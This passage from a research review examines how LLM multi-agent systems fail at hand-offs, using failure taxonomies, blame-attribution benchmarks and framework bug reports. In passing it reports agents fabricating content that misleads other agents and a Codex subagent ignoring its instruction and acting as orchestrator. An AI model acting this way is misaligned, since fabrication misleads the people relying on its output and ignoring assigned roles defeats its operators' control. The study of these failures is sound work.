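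Most of the increase comes from modes that fit badly. Step repetition usually happens within one agent or one conversation. HyperAgent's planner, for example, produced the same paragraph of reasoning twice. The hotel guest's duplicate confirmation email is different, because neither of the subagents behind it repeated a step. The verification modes cover errors that nobody caught, whether or not they passed between agents. In one example, a shopper bought 20 fish, but the agent doing the sum treated 20 as the price of the fish, and nobody checked.

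Lost context is easier to estimate. It accounts for about 3% of failures if only withheld information and ignored input are counted, and about 15% if lost history, resets and failures to ask are included. The lower figure is probably too low because of the HyperAgent cases. The higher figure includes failures that don't involve other agents, such as an agent losing track of its own conversation.

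MAST covers the other delegation failures even less well. It has no mode for inconsistent interfaces. If the hotel's payment and reservation subagents follow different but reasonable conventions and never discuss them, an annotator will find no withheld message or ignored advice to mark in their trace. Dropped subtasks have the same problem. Error propagation does appear in the examples. In one, HyperAgent's executor noted that some test output was "just an example", and the planner thanked it for running the test. But MAST's modes don't distinguish this from an agent failing to check its own arithmetic.

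The public dataset, *MAD*, records only whether each failure mode occurred in a trace. An agent that repeats a step twice therefore counts the same as one that repeats it fifty times, and the labels don't identify which agent did it. Cemri and colleagues observe that withholding appeared almost exclusively in failed runs and suggest that it is especially likely to ruin a task, but this comparison rests on very few cases. The percentages for ChatDev and MetaGPT are consistent with samples of 30 runs each, which would mean that withholding occurred in one failed run of each system.

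### Classifying the message instead of the run

*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different unit of analysis, the message from one agent to the next. Annotators labelled these messages in 824 execution logs, with high agreement (kappa = 0.84). The paper sorts the errors into four types, three of which correspond closely to delegation failures.

- Data gaps (29.1% of the errors) are missing details, such as a unit, a condition or a boundary case. These are lost context.
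- In referential drift (27.3%), two agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing. The hotel's two meanings of "end date" are an example, so this is the inconsistent interface that MAST lacks.
- Signal corruption (36.8%) is a wrong intermediate result that later agents accept and reuse, which is error propagation.
- A capability gap (6.8%) means that the work went to an agent unsuited to it.

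Duplicated and dropped subtasks have no type of their own, which makes sense for a method that looks at one message at a time.

AgentAsk's 29% for data gaps can't be compared directly with MAST's figure of under 1% for information withholding, because the two have different denominators. AgentAsk's four types add up to 100% of the errors found at hand-offs, so they show the mix of those errors but not how often hand-offs fail. MAST's shares cover everything that went wrong, including agents failing to follow instructions or to stop. AgentAsk's mix also varies. On the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used for testing, data gaps made up 36.8% of errors, signal corruption 30.9%, referential drift 20.7% and capability gaps 11.6%.

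They also tried a remedy. A separate model reads each message before it goes on and decides whether to put a short question to one of the agents. With GPT-4o-mini running the agents, a small model trained for this role raised average scores by about 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points across four frameworks. GPT-5 in the same role, without that training, raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points. (The abstract credits the trained model with gains of up to 4.69%, but that figure belongs to GPT-5.)

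Most of the gain on one test came without a stronger model. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 1.84 points with GPT-5 as the questioner and by 1.36 points with GPT-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agents. This suggests that the gain does not come mainly from a strong model reading every message and adding better reasoning to the conversation. If it did, it would be weak evidence about hand-offs.

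A single question settled 82.5% of the data gaps but only 58.3% of the cases of referential drift. A case counted as settled if the questioning model judged that no second question was needed, which is a lenient standard. Still, it is plausible that data gaps would be easier to settle, because an agent can often tell that a figure is missing, whereas two agents using the same word in different senses may not notice the difference.

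All five benchmarks consist of short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. A single model with simple prompting averaged about 76% on them, and the unmodified multi-agent frameworks scored 78% to 80%. Hand-offs in a month-long project would contain far more information, so the mix of errors and the benefit of asking may not be the same there.

### Failures that depend on the design

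Some common failures fit neither list. *MASLab* (2025) examined runs of AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first has to name a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, output in the wrong format caused 53% of the failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. These were interface failures between the model and the software around it: the program couldn't read the reply, so the run produced no answer. *MASLab* chose the case because it was an outlier, and stronger models make fewer formatting mistakes, so the percentages don't show how often other systems fail this way.

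*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) builds a taxonomy for agents that each keep a private context, and compares it with MAST. It finds no counterpart for three of MAST's failure modes (step repetition, lost history and conversation reset) because they presuppose a process the agents share. Those three make up 21% of MAST's October labels. Subagents that start with empty contexts are more like these private agents than like two agents in one long conversation, so those failures may have little to do with modern delegation. This argument is slightly overstated, though, because a single subagent can still fill up its own context and start repeating itself.

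The new taxonomy includes failure modes that MAST lacks, such as agents never discovering a capability that another agent has. It also includes a mode called delegation without integration. The closest match in MAST is ignoring another agent's input, which accounts for under 2% of MAST's labels.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that generates a separate taxonomy for each system from that system's own traces instead of using a fixed list. Some codes apply to the system as a whole, some to particular roles and some to the subject matter. AdaMAST generated 13 role-specific codes for a multi-agent system for computer science problems, but none for a simple arrangement of one solver and one verifier. A separate taxonomy should help a developer who is debugging one product, but counts from different taxonomies can't be added up to show how common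 lost context is in general.

Papers that use MAST do not always follow its definitions, even though these are fixed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses MAST to classify three failed forecasts by teams of agents. In one, later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents had found any real evidence, which fits MAST's verification modes well. In another, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates. The paper loosely assigns this failure to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents working from different interpretations of the target, but MAST defines mode 2.4 as information withholding.

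### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether two design changes would reduce failures in ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. In the traces, agents ended discussions with their superiors before dealing with all the requirements. The first change rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion and the testers had to look for unusual cases. The second replaced the one-way sequence of stages with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review, or when the loop reached a maximum number of rounds.

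The same model solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) at the start, 11 (34.4%) with the new instructions, and 13 (40.6%) with the loop. Gains of three and five tasks could easily be luck. On HumanEval, a larger set of short programming problems, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

A similar test on AG2 used 200 mathematics exercises and six repetitions. Better instructions raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped GPT-4o by a similar amount but made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4, so the benefit of a design can depend on the model.

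The two ChatDev changes affected who may end a discussion and how thoroughly the work gets reviewed. They did little to change what agents tell each other, so they provide little evidence about whether better briefs or reports would help.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues cite these results as evidence for their conjecture that better models won't be enough. The interventions support only the weaker claim that design changes can help while the model stays the same. Better models might help as much or more. Cemri and colleagues themselves argue that inter-agent failures occur because agents are bad at working out what other agents need to know, and they suggest targeted training, which would change the models, as part of the solution.

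The paper's data on open models allow a better test. ChatDev and MetaGPT each ran 100 tasks with CodeLlama-7B and 100 with the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The CodeLlama runs averaged 6.9 of the 14 failure modes, and the Qwen runs averaged 2.5. The size of the drop varied widely across modes.

| Mode | CodeLlama, of 200 runs | Qwen, of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | 69 | 1 |
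| Conversation reset | 59 | 2 |
| Task derailment | 133 | 9 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 82 | 14 |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 31 | 5 |
| Incorrect verification | 125 | 44 |
| Step repetition | 196 | 131 |
| Premature termination | 51 | 48 |

The failure modes closest to lost context nearly disappeared with the stronger model. Repetition fell much less and premature termination hardly changed; those two depended more on the framework. When both frameworks used Qwen, ChatDev repeated steps in 96 of 100 runs and MetaGPT in 35. ChatDev stopped too early in 1 run and MetaGPT in 47, while ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT in 3.

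These figures suggest the conjecture is right about some modes and wrong about others. The framework sets the rules for when to stop, so a better model under bad rules will still tend to stop at the wrong time. Keeping track of a conversation and using what another agent said depend much more on the model. But both models are old, neither framework has an orchestrator that writes briefs during the run, and the comparison provides almost no evidence about withholding, which o1 marked in only 2 of the 400 runs.

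Which of two stronger models performs better also depends on the task. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both still had many verification failures.

Studies from 2026 cover newer models, though none near the current frontier. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST to describe failures in multi-agent systems that adapt their own structure and run on two small open models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares three models and finds fewer failures in the strongest. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

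Some of the gap between failed and successful runs follows from the definition, since in a run that ends in a wrong answer, an agent has usually accepted that answer. The comparison across models is more informative. Among successful runs, where that explanation does not apply, Gemini's rate is less than a third of either other model's. So verification, which Cemri and colleagues found to be a problem for both GPT-4o and Claude, seems to improve with better models. Controlled experiments have since found at least one hand-off error that the strongest models avoid, which is evidence against a strong version of the conjecture.

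## Studies of which agent caused the failure

MAST's labels record which problems occurred in a run, but not which agent caused them. Developers need to know the cause to fix most failures. A stronger subagent won't help much if the orchestrator wrote a bad plan or brief, and rewriting the brief won't help if a subagent botched a clear assignment. The orchestrator may also have received everything it needed but combined it wrongly. Failure attribution means reading the trace of a failed run and identifying the agent and the step responsible.

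### What makes an error decisive

Most of this research relies on a counterfactual definition of the "decisive error" from Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The decisive error is the earliest step in a failed run at which the run would have succeeded if the agent's action had been replaced with a correct one and the rest of the run had unfolded from there. The agent that acted at that step is held responsible for the failure.

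Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t. A candidate for the decisive error is any pair (i,t) for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0. The decisive error is the candidate with the smallest t.

By this test, a mistake that another agent later repairs is not decisive, however careless it was. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes up content after an earlier search missed it. A later search could still have supplied the missing information, but other agents can't easily check the made-up content, and it misleads them for the rest of the run.

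In an invented run, the hotel owner asks for the cheapest airport shuttle that runs on Sundays.

1. The orchestrator decides that one search will be enough.
2. It briefs a subagent to find the cheapest airport shuttle, leaving out Sundays.
3. The subagent opens an old price list.
4. It reports that Company A is the cheapest.
5. The orchestrator recommends Company A to the owner.

The right answer is Company B, because Company A has since closed and never ran on Sundays. With a correct brief, the subagent would have seen even from the old price list that Company A had no Sunday service, and picked Company B. With the current list, it would not have found Company A at all and would have picked the next cheapest, Company B, which happens to run on Sundays. Correcting either the brief or the search would have led to the right answer, so both are candidates. Checking the answer against the owner's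 request at step 5 might have done so too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can pass the test in this way. The rule picks the earliest, which attributes the failure to the orchestrator's brief.

This rule makes the orchestrator's briefing look worse and its integration look better. A brief always comes before the work it describes, so the orchestrator gets the blame whenever correcting either one would have saved the run. Integration comes last, so if a final check would have caught a subagent's mistake, the subagent gets the blame and the orchestrator's missed check goes unrecorded. The net effect on the orchestrator's share of blame depends on which kind of case is more common.

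Annotators also have to decide how good an action must be to count as "correct". A correct brief for the shuttle search would have mentioned Sundays, but a better one would also have warned the subagent about old price lists. An orchestrator with enough foresight could prevent almost any mistake by a subagent, so if "correct" required that much foresight, annotators would blame the orchestrator for nearly every failure.

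Some failures have no single decisive error. Suppose the old list wrongly showed Company A running on Sundays, and the current list included a cheap Company C that did not run then. Correcting the brief alone would still lead to Company A, and correcting the search alone would lead to Company C. For such cases, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *ASCon* (2026) instead allows several faulty agents per run, each with its own faulty steps. That seems closer to the way long runs fail. A sample annotation of Magentic-One in *AgentRx* (2026) lists more than a dozen failures, some by the web-browsing agent and some by the orchestrator.

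### Labels from experts reading logs

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. There are so many systems because most of the failures come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task. The rest come from Magentic-One, whose logs are about three times as long. Three expert annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, a combined average of about 27 minutes per failure, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels.

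Blame is hard to assign partly because the logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer could not reliably assign blame from outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Without the inputs, a reader often can't tell whether a subagent ignored a fact, which is an ordinary error, or never received it, which means the context was lost in the hand-off.

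Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, that also records the inputs. It contains 220 failures from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a programming system with only one agent. Even with full traces, experts' initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step. They then settled their differences by discussion.

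TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses it, the missed check is the decisive step. In the shuttle run, an orchestrator with a duty to check the recommendation would get the blame for merging at step 5 instead of for briefing at step 2. Labels from the two benchmarks can therefore name the same agent for different reasons.

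### The orchestrator's share of the blame

Who&When mainly reports how well models can identify the agent that caused a failure, not how failures divide between orchestrators and workers. Chen and colleagues come closest to providing a count. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, while agents that act on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code, were responsible for about half. Chen and colleagues also charted Who&When's labels and found a very similar pattern, so orchestrators probably caused a minority of failures there too.

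Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They ran four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the subagents, then labelled the failures by hand. On average, the orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of the failures and the subagents for 32.3%. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that answers questions from news and a knowledge graph. In that system, the orchestrator often chose poor search strategies or failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its subagents, which is a failure of integration.

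The choice of systems doesn't fully explain the gap, because both studies include Magentic-One or a version of it. The subagents' share was at most 36.2% in each of Zhu and colleagues' systems, so the orchestrator's share in their version of Magentic-One must have been at least 63.8%.

The labelling rules probably explain more. Zhu and colleagues sorted failures by kind, assigning planning and routing errors to the orchestrator and tool errors to the subagents. They also observe that orchestrators absorb some of their subagents' failures. When a subagent returns a bad result, the orchestrator may notice and change the plan. If it then loses track of the task and repeats itself or stops too early, the failure counts against the orchestrator, even though a subagent's error led to it. Under Who&When's rule, the failure would count against the subagent if correcting its error would have saved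 the run.

Other counts vary even more. In *Multi²* (2026), a planner sets sub-goals for a second component that carries them out in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Bad sub-goals accounted for only 2 of 54 failures on one set of tasks and 4 of 68 on a less familiar set. A planner may have few opportunities for error in such chores. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes 34.5% of failures in a code-writing system to dividing the task badly, and none in two other systems. One of those two, SWE-Agent, has no other agent to delegate to. The percentages are consistent with samples of 29, 19 and 39 failures from the three systems.

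The share of failures attributed to the orchestrator ranges from under 4% to 79%, so there is no general figure for how often it is at fault. There is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes it makes. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that delegating agents in business workflows repeatedly failed to delegate at all, left out information the other agent needed, or delegated at the wrong time. In one case, an agent assigned a testing task before it had created the code branch to be tested and didn't assign it again afterwards, which would look like the tester's failure to anyone who examined only the tester.

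### Can a model find the culprit?

Expert annotation is slow, so Who&When also tested three ways of using GPT-4o to annotate the logs. The first gave the model the whole log at once. The second revealed the log one step at a time until the model judged a step to be decisive. The third used binary search, in which the model repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error until one step remained.

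Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for identifying the agent responsible, at 53.5%, and going through the log step by step was the most accurate for identifying the step, at 14.2%. Binary search was not the best method for either task. Accuracy also fell as logs got longer. According to Wang and colleagues, accuracy at identifying the step averaged around 15% in logs of about ten steps and was close to zero in logs approaching a hundred.

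Failures are much easier to attribute with more information about the run. On TraceElephant, GPT-4o could look up the inputs and outputs of any step, and it named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures were 54% and 17%. Some of the poor results on Who&When are therefore due to information missing from its logs.

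Better models also help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer OpenAI and Anthropic models on Who&When. The short logs in Who&When come from Captain-Agent and the long ones from Magentic-One.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
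|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These are large gains over 14.2%, but finding the step is still hard, especially in long logs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on steps in long logs amounts to one log. Zheng and colleagues see no clear trend with model capability and call the advantage over small open models on long logs modest. This understates the advantage, since the seven small models found the right step in at most 11% of the long logs, while the five in the table found it in 25% to 39%.

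Agent scores on long logs overstate how well models diagnose failures. A few agents do most of the work in these logs, so a model can often name the right one without knowing what went wrong. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 61% of the long logs but the right step in only 7%. Even a perfect score would only show agreement with labels that the experts were often unsure about.

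Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models have more information about the failure than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to identify the decisive step. For Qwen2.5 7B on short logs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples that the prompted model was not given, so some of the gain may come from regularities in the labels, such as where in a log the errors tend to fall. On long logs, the best classifier was right 28.6% of the time, the same as Sonnet 5 answering the question without a classifier.

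Wang and colleagues have an existing language model map the dependencies between steps, then estimate how correcting each suspect step would change the outcome. This raised step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) instead uses a lightweight scoring model that takes a step's position into account. It found the faulty step more accurately than language-model judges and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Because it relies partly on position, it could do well on this benchmark but badly on a system whose errors occur at different points.

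Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's runs into thirds and found that the model located the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last. This matters particularly for the orchestrator, because its plans and initial briefs are in the first third. A bad division of work may cause no visible trouble until a subagent fails much later, and a developer who relies on a model to read the logs will probably fix the subagent instead of the plan.

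### Different judges, different diagnoses

Models also disagree about the cause of a failure. In *MAESTRO*, a suite for testing multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b judge the same final responses, using the same correct answers and list of failure types. The three models often agreed on whether a run had succeeded, but disagreed on what had gone wrong. In one run, the final response was an apology that the system's tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. One model classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact.

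This disagreement concerns the type of failure, not which agent was responsible, and the judges are old models. It still matters for attribution, because deciding which step to correct requires some view of what went wrong. The judges had little evidence, since they saw the outcome but not the signals the system produced while running. Ma and colleagues describe a system that kept producing the right answer inside a review loop but never finished. A monitor would record a failure during the run, while a judge reading the history afterwards could mark it as a success.

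### Blame is not the same as competence

Attribution can settle some individual cases. Ma and colleagues found runs in which one agent retrieved the correct answer, but the agent in charge of revising the plan repeatedly rejected it until time ran out. The failure was in how the system used the first agent's result.

Shares of blame are much less informative about competence, because each side's share depends on how well the other performs. Suppose that in 100 runs, the orchestrator's mistakes ruin 10 and the subagents' mistakes ruin 30, so the orchestrator's share of the blame is 25%. If better subagents ruin only 5 runs, its share rises to 67%, although it performs exactly as before. These two shares happen to be close to those in TraceElephant and in Zhu and colleagues' study. A good orchestrator can therefore have a high share of the blame if its subagents are very good.

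Some failures may not be caused by either agent alone. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) pairs a planner with an actor on grid-based puzzles and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the failures. In 85.0% of them, the planner and the actor had incompatible beliefs about the state of the puzzle. In 31.1%, the actor didn't pursue the sub-goal it received, and many runs had both problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed only 8.4% to a lack of planning or acting ability, but it used that category only when it found neither of the other two problems. A failure caused by a planner misreading the board would count as incompatible beliefs, so 8.4% is probably too low.

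The counterfactual that defines a decisive error is also hard to test. A model judge only estimates what would have happened, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges. Chen and colleagues reran systems from a suspected step with a correction in place, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but they watched only the next three steps instead of letting each run finish. Many failures came from the design of the whole system. In those runs, even a good correction did not guarantee success, and the fault may not lie in any one step.

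Changing the orchestrator's model while keeping the subagents the same measures the orchestrator's competence more directly. Zhu and colleagues did this on 679 synthetic tasks, with seven subagents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. As orchestrator, GPT-5 got 30.2% of steps right at low reasoning effort and 25.1% at high. Qwen3-Max got 41.3% right with reasoning turned off and did worse with it on. Shares of blame could not have revealed this difference between orchestrators. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning draws the model's attention away from its instructions and the subagents' reports. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may handle long reasoning better.

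## Bug reports from multi-agent software frameworks

Some hand-offs fail even though no agent made a mistake. Agents exchange briefs and reports through ordinary software, and a bug in that software can keep an orchestrator's brief from arriving, however well written it is. Most developers rely on a framework, a library that starts the agents, carries their messages and stores the data they share. Users report problems with a framework by posting issues on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and researchers have begun to collect and classify these issues.

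### From 22,848 issues to 944

For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Rehman, Kashif and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Most were unrelated to agents working together, including installation errors and at least one request for access to a chat channel. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to pick out the relevant issues. It flagged 2,335, and one researcher reviewed these by hand and kept 944.

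They had first tested DeepSeek-R1 on 500 randomly chosen issues. Two people labelled the same issues independently, with high agreement (kappa = 0.82), and settled on 102 as relevant. The model flagged 110 and agreed with the human labels on 452 of the 500, or 90.4%. Most of the issues were irrelevant, so a filter that rejected everything would have agreed on 398, or 79.6%. The totals imply that the model missed 20 of the 102 relevant issues and wrongly flagged 28 others. Reviewing the flagged issues by hand removes the false alarms but can't recover the misses, which tended to be issues that never explicitly mention multiple agents.

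About 20% of the random sample was relevant, which would mean roughly 4,700 relevant issues in the full collection, five times the 944 in the final selection. Missing a fifth of the relevant issues explains only a small part of this gap, so the researchers probably applied stricter criteria for the final selection. The 944 issues are a good source of real examples, but they are not a complete count.

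### What users reported

Rehman and colleagues sorted the 944 issues into 17 categories. The largest is orchestration and execution problems (22.0%), followed by memory and state problems (14.7%). The third largest is feature requests (13.2%), so not all of the issues describe a failure.

Each category contains narrower types, and several of these correspond to delegation failures.

| Type of issue | Number | Nearest delegation failure |
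|---|---|---|
| Coordination and hand-off | 62 | Could be any except error propagation |
| Context loss (in stored or shared memory) | 42 | Lost context |
| Control-flow error | 40 | Dropped subtask, mostly |
| Inconsistent state | 36 | Lost context |
| Wrongly formatted message | 12 | Inconsistent interface |
| Task not given to the right agent | 7 | Dropped subtask |
| Task duplication | 4 | Duplicated subtask |

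These seven types add up to 203 issues, or 22% of the total. The largest of them combines delays, duplicated work and incomplete work, so the table can't show which delegation failure is most common. None of the types corresponds to error propagation. When one agent repeats another's false claim, the framework has delivered the message correctly, so there is no framework bug to report.

The "integration issue" category (6.7%) covers problems with connections to outside services, models and software libraries, such as a Gemini model rejecting a request with badly formed parameters. It does not cover failures to combine subagents' results, which are mostly under orchestration or memory.

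### Four bugs in detail

**A brief in the wrong format.** In CrewAI, a manager agent delegates by calling a tool with a task, some context and the name of a coworker. The tool accepts only plain text for the task and the context, but in issue 2606 the manager sent dictionaries, which are sets of labelled values. A user with the same problem posted the rejected values on CrewAI's forum in *Multi-agent Work*. The task was a dictionary with a "description" containing the assignment and a "type" marking it as text. Another forum post, *Error with hierarchical agent*, shows that the tool's own instructions present each argument as a dictionary with those same two labels, and the manager seems to have followed that format. The coworker never received the brief, which may have been good. This is an inconsistent interface, though between the manager and the delegation tool rather than between two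 parts of the work. Rehman and colleagues classify the issue under orchestration in one place and under tools in another.

**Results lost in merging.** In ADK issue 1153, several subagents ran in parallel and each updated a shared record. When the framework combined their updates, some were missing from the final version. This can happen if every subagent starts from the same copy of the record and the last one to finish overwrites the others. On the booking site, the reservation subagent's room list would vanish when the payment subagent saved its prices. This is context lost at integration, though to the user it would look like a dropped subtask.

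**A sequence that stops early.** ADK also lets a developer run subagents in a fixed order. In the example from Google's *Sequential agents*, one subagent writes code, another reviews it and a third improves it, with each output stored for the next subagent to use. In issue 573, a user reported that nothing ran after the first subagent. In Google's example, this failure would give the user code that no agent had reviewed. The framework, rather than an agent, dropped the later subtasks, even though the developer had specified every step.

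The documentation for PraisonAI, another framework, includes an example in which three tasks run in parallel and an aggregator then summarises their results. In issue 864, a user reported that the three tasks repeated in a loop, the aggregator never started, and the process never finished. This failure combines duplicated and dropped subtasks, and it happened even when the agents had only trivial tools to run. The project closed the issue, but the problem persisted, and mzazakeith reported it again in a new issue, *Agentic parallelization mode*, with the note "Issue #864 not fixed". A study that includes only closed issues may therefore include some that were not solved.

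### Causes and fixes

Rehman and colleagues found an identifiable cause for 57% of the issues and a solution for 45%. They attribute 65 of the 114 causes of orchestration issues to "workflow problems" and 43 of the 84 causes of memory issues to "memory problems". These labels come close to restating the issue. The individual cases are more informative:

- In PraisonAI, the framework added the user's message to the history only after the model had processed the hand-off, so the receiving agent had no task.
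- In ADK, the framework misclassified some of the events that the next agent needed and filtered them out during the hand-off. The next agent then produced nothing.
- Also in ADK, the framework labelled one agent's replies as if the user had written them, and the agents that read them misunderstood the conversation.
- In another PraisonAI case, the context in an agent's memory did not reach its tools. The tools fell back on a built-in default, and the agents kept working on the placeholder address example.com instead of the site the user had named.

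All four are cases of lost context in which the brief itself may have been fine.

Most of the solutions changed code. Of the 79 for orchestration issues, 38 changed the workflow, 14 improved error handling and 10 changed infrastructure such as databases and memory storage. Of the 60 for memory issues, 23 changed infrastructure and 17 changed the workflow. The study counts prompt changes as configuration changes, and each group had only five of those. One solution in AutoGen was to end a conversation with a function call instead of relying on the model to write a particular word. In Agno, another framework, a user suggested passing agents a key to a large dataset so that they would not have to copy the data from one to the next.

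Wording may matter more often than the small number of prompt changes suggests, because a developer who wrote a bad prompt can rewrite it and has little reason to report a bug in the framework.

### Is the code at fault, or the model?

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) distinguishes three levels of failure. A framework-level bug is a defect in the framework's own code and does not depend on how capable the model is. An application-level bug is a mistake by the developer using the framework. In a task-level failure, all the code works as intended but the agent still fails, for instance because the model made something up. The distinction helps predict which failures a better model or a corrected framework will fix. If ADK's code skips a subagent, a better model won't make it run, while an orchestrator can still leave the January closure out of a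 brief after the framework is corrected.

Zhang and colleagues studied only the framework level, collecting 409 fixed bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. Faults in coordinating agents caused 16 of the bugs (3.9%), and faults in managing the information available to agents caused 24 (5.9%). 82 of the bugs (20%) were in the orchestration code, but only 32 of these had causes specific to agents, so many orchestration bugs are mistakes that programmers make in any software.

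Two of their examples are close to being model errors. In SmolAgents, the manager's built-in instructions said to delegate with an argument called "request", but the correct name was "task", so delegation failed when the manager followed them. The instructions were part of the framework, and the developers corrected them. In another SmolAgents issue, a user asked for two web searches in parallel, and the manager gave its final answer before it had collected both results. The developers fixed this in the framework too, although it looks like a bad decision by the model.

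*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies bugs that appear only when a model responds in a particular way and the surrounding program handles the response badly. It identifies 255 such bugs among 3,037 actively discussed issues in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In one, a Codex subagent started with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. Codex added a message telling the subagent to treat the next message as its own task, but the subagent ignored this and tried to start subagents of its own, as if it were the orchestrator. The copied conversation seems to have confused the subagent about its role.

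Users and developers often disagree about where to fix such bugs. Users proposed changes to the program, or complained about it, in 168 of the 255 cases. Developers merged a change to the program in 62, explicitly blamed the model in 39, and discussed another 116 without settling where the fix belonged. Their response depended on the type of bug. When a model called a tool with unexpected arguments, they merged a fix 22 times and blamed the model 5 times. When a model ignored instructions, as the Codex subagent did, they merged a fix 11 times and blamed the model 22 times. This makes sense, because a program can check whether an argument is text much more easily than whether an agent is doing the job it was given.

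### Failures that nobody reports

Bug reports are good evidence that a defect exists, and often of how it works, but they can't show how often runs fail. Users don't report successful runs, and a popular framework collects more reports than an obscure one with the same defects. Google's ADK and Agno supplied 268 of the 944 issues. The 22.0% for orchestration problems isn't comparable with MAST's 32% for inter-agent misalignment, which is a share of the labels on traces. Rehman and colleagues collected their issues in November 2025, so many of the bugs probably no longer exist.

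Bug reports also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 54% of the bugs caused a crash or an error message, and they acknowledge that relying on resolved issues leaves out silent and unreported failures. Chen and colleagues included bugs without requiring a fix, and silent errors, where the agent seems to work normally but the result is wrong, were the largest group in their collection (108 of 255). The two collections cover different kinds of bugs, which limits the comparison. Still, silent errors are hard to reproduce, and a bug that developers can't reproduce is less likely to get a confirmed fix. Rehman and colleagues report that 27 of 128 unsolved issues involved problems that were difficult to reproduce.

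Errors in a well-formed brief are the hardest for this kind of research to find. If the orchestrator leaves the January closure out of the reservation brief, the brief is still valid text, the tool accepts it, and the right subagent receives all of it. The framework has no defect, and no error message appears. To find the error, someone would have to compare the brief with the information the orchestrator had when it wrote it.

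## Experiments on what is lost in a hand-off

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared briefs from 292 runs with the information the orchestrator had when it wrote them. It tracked a few exact details that are easy to find in a log. Other researchers decide in advance what information the orchestrator gets, then examine what it passes on. Experiments like these can detect the silent losses that bug reports miss, though most use short, artificial tasks.

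### A missing field name

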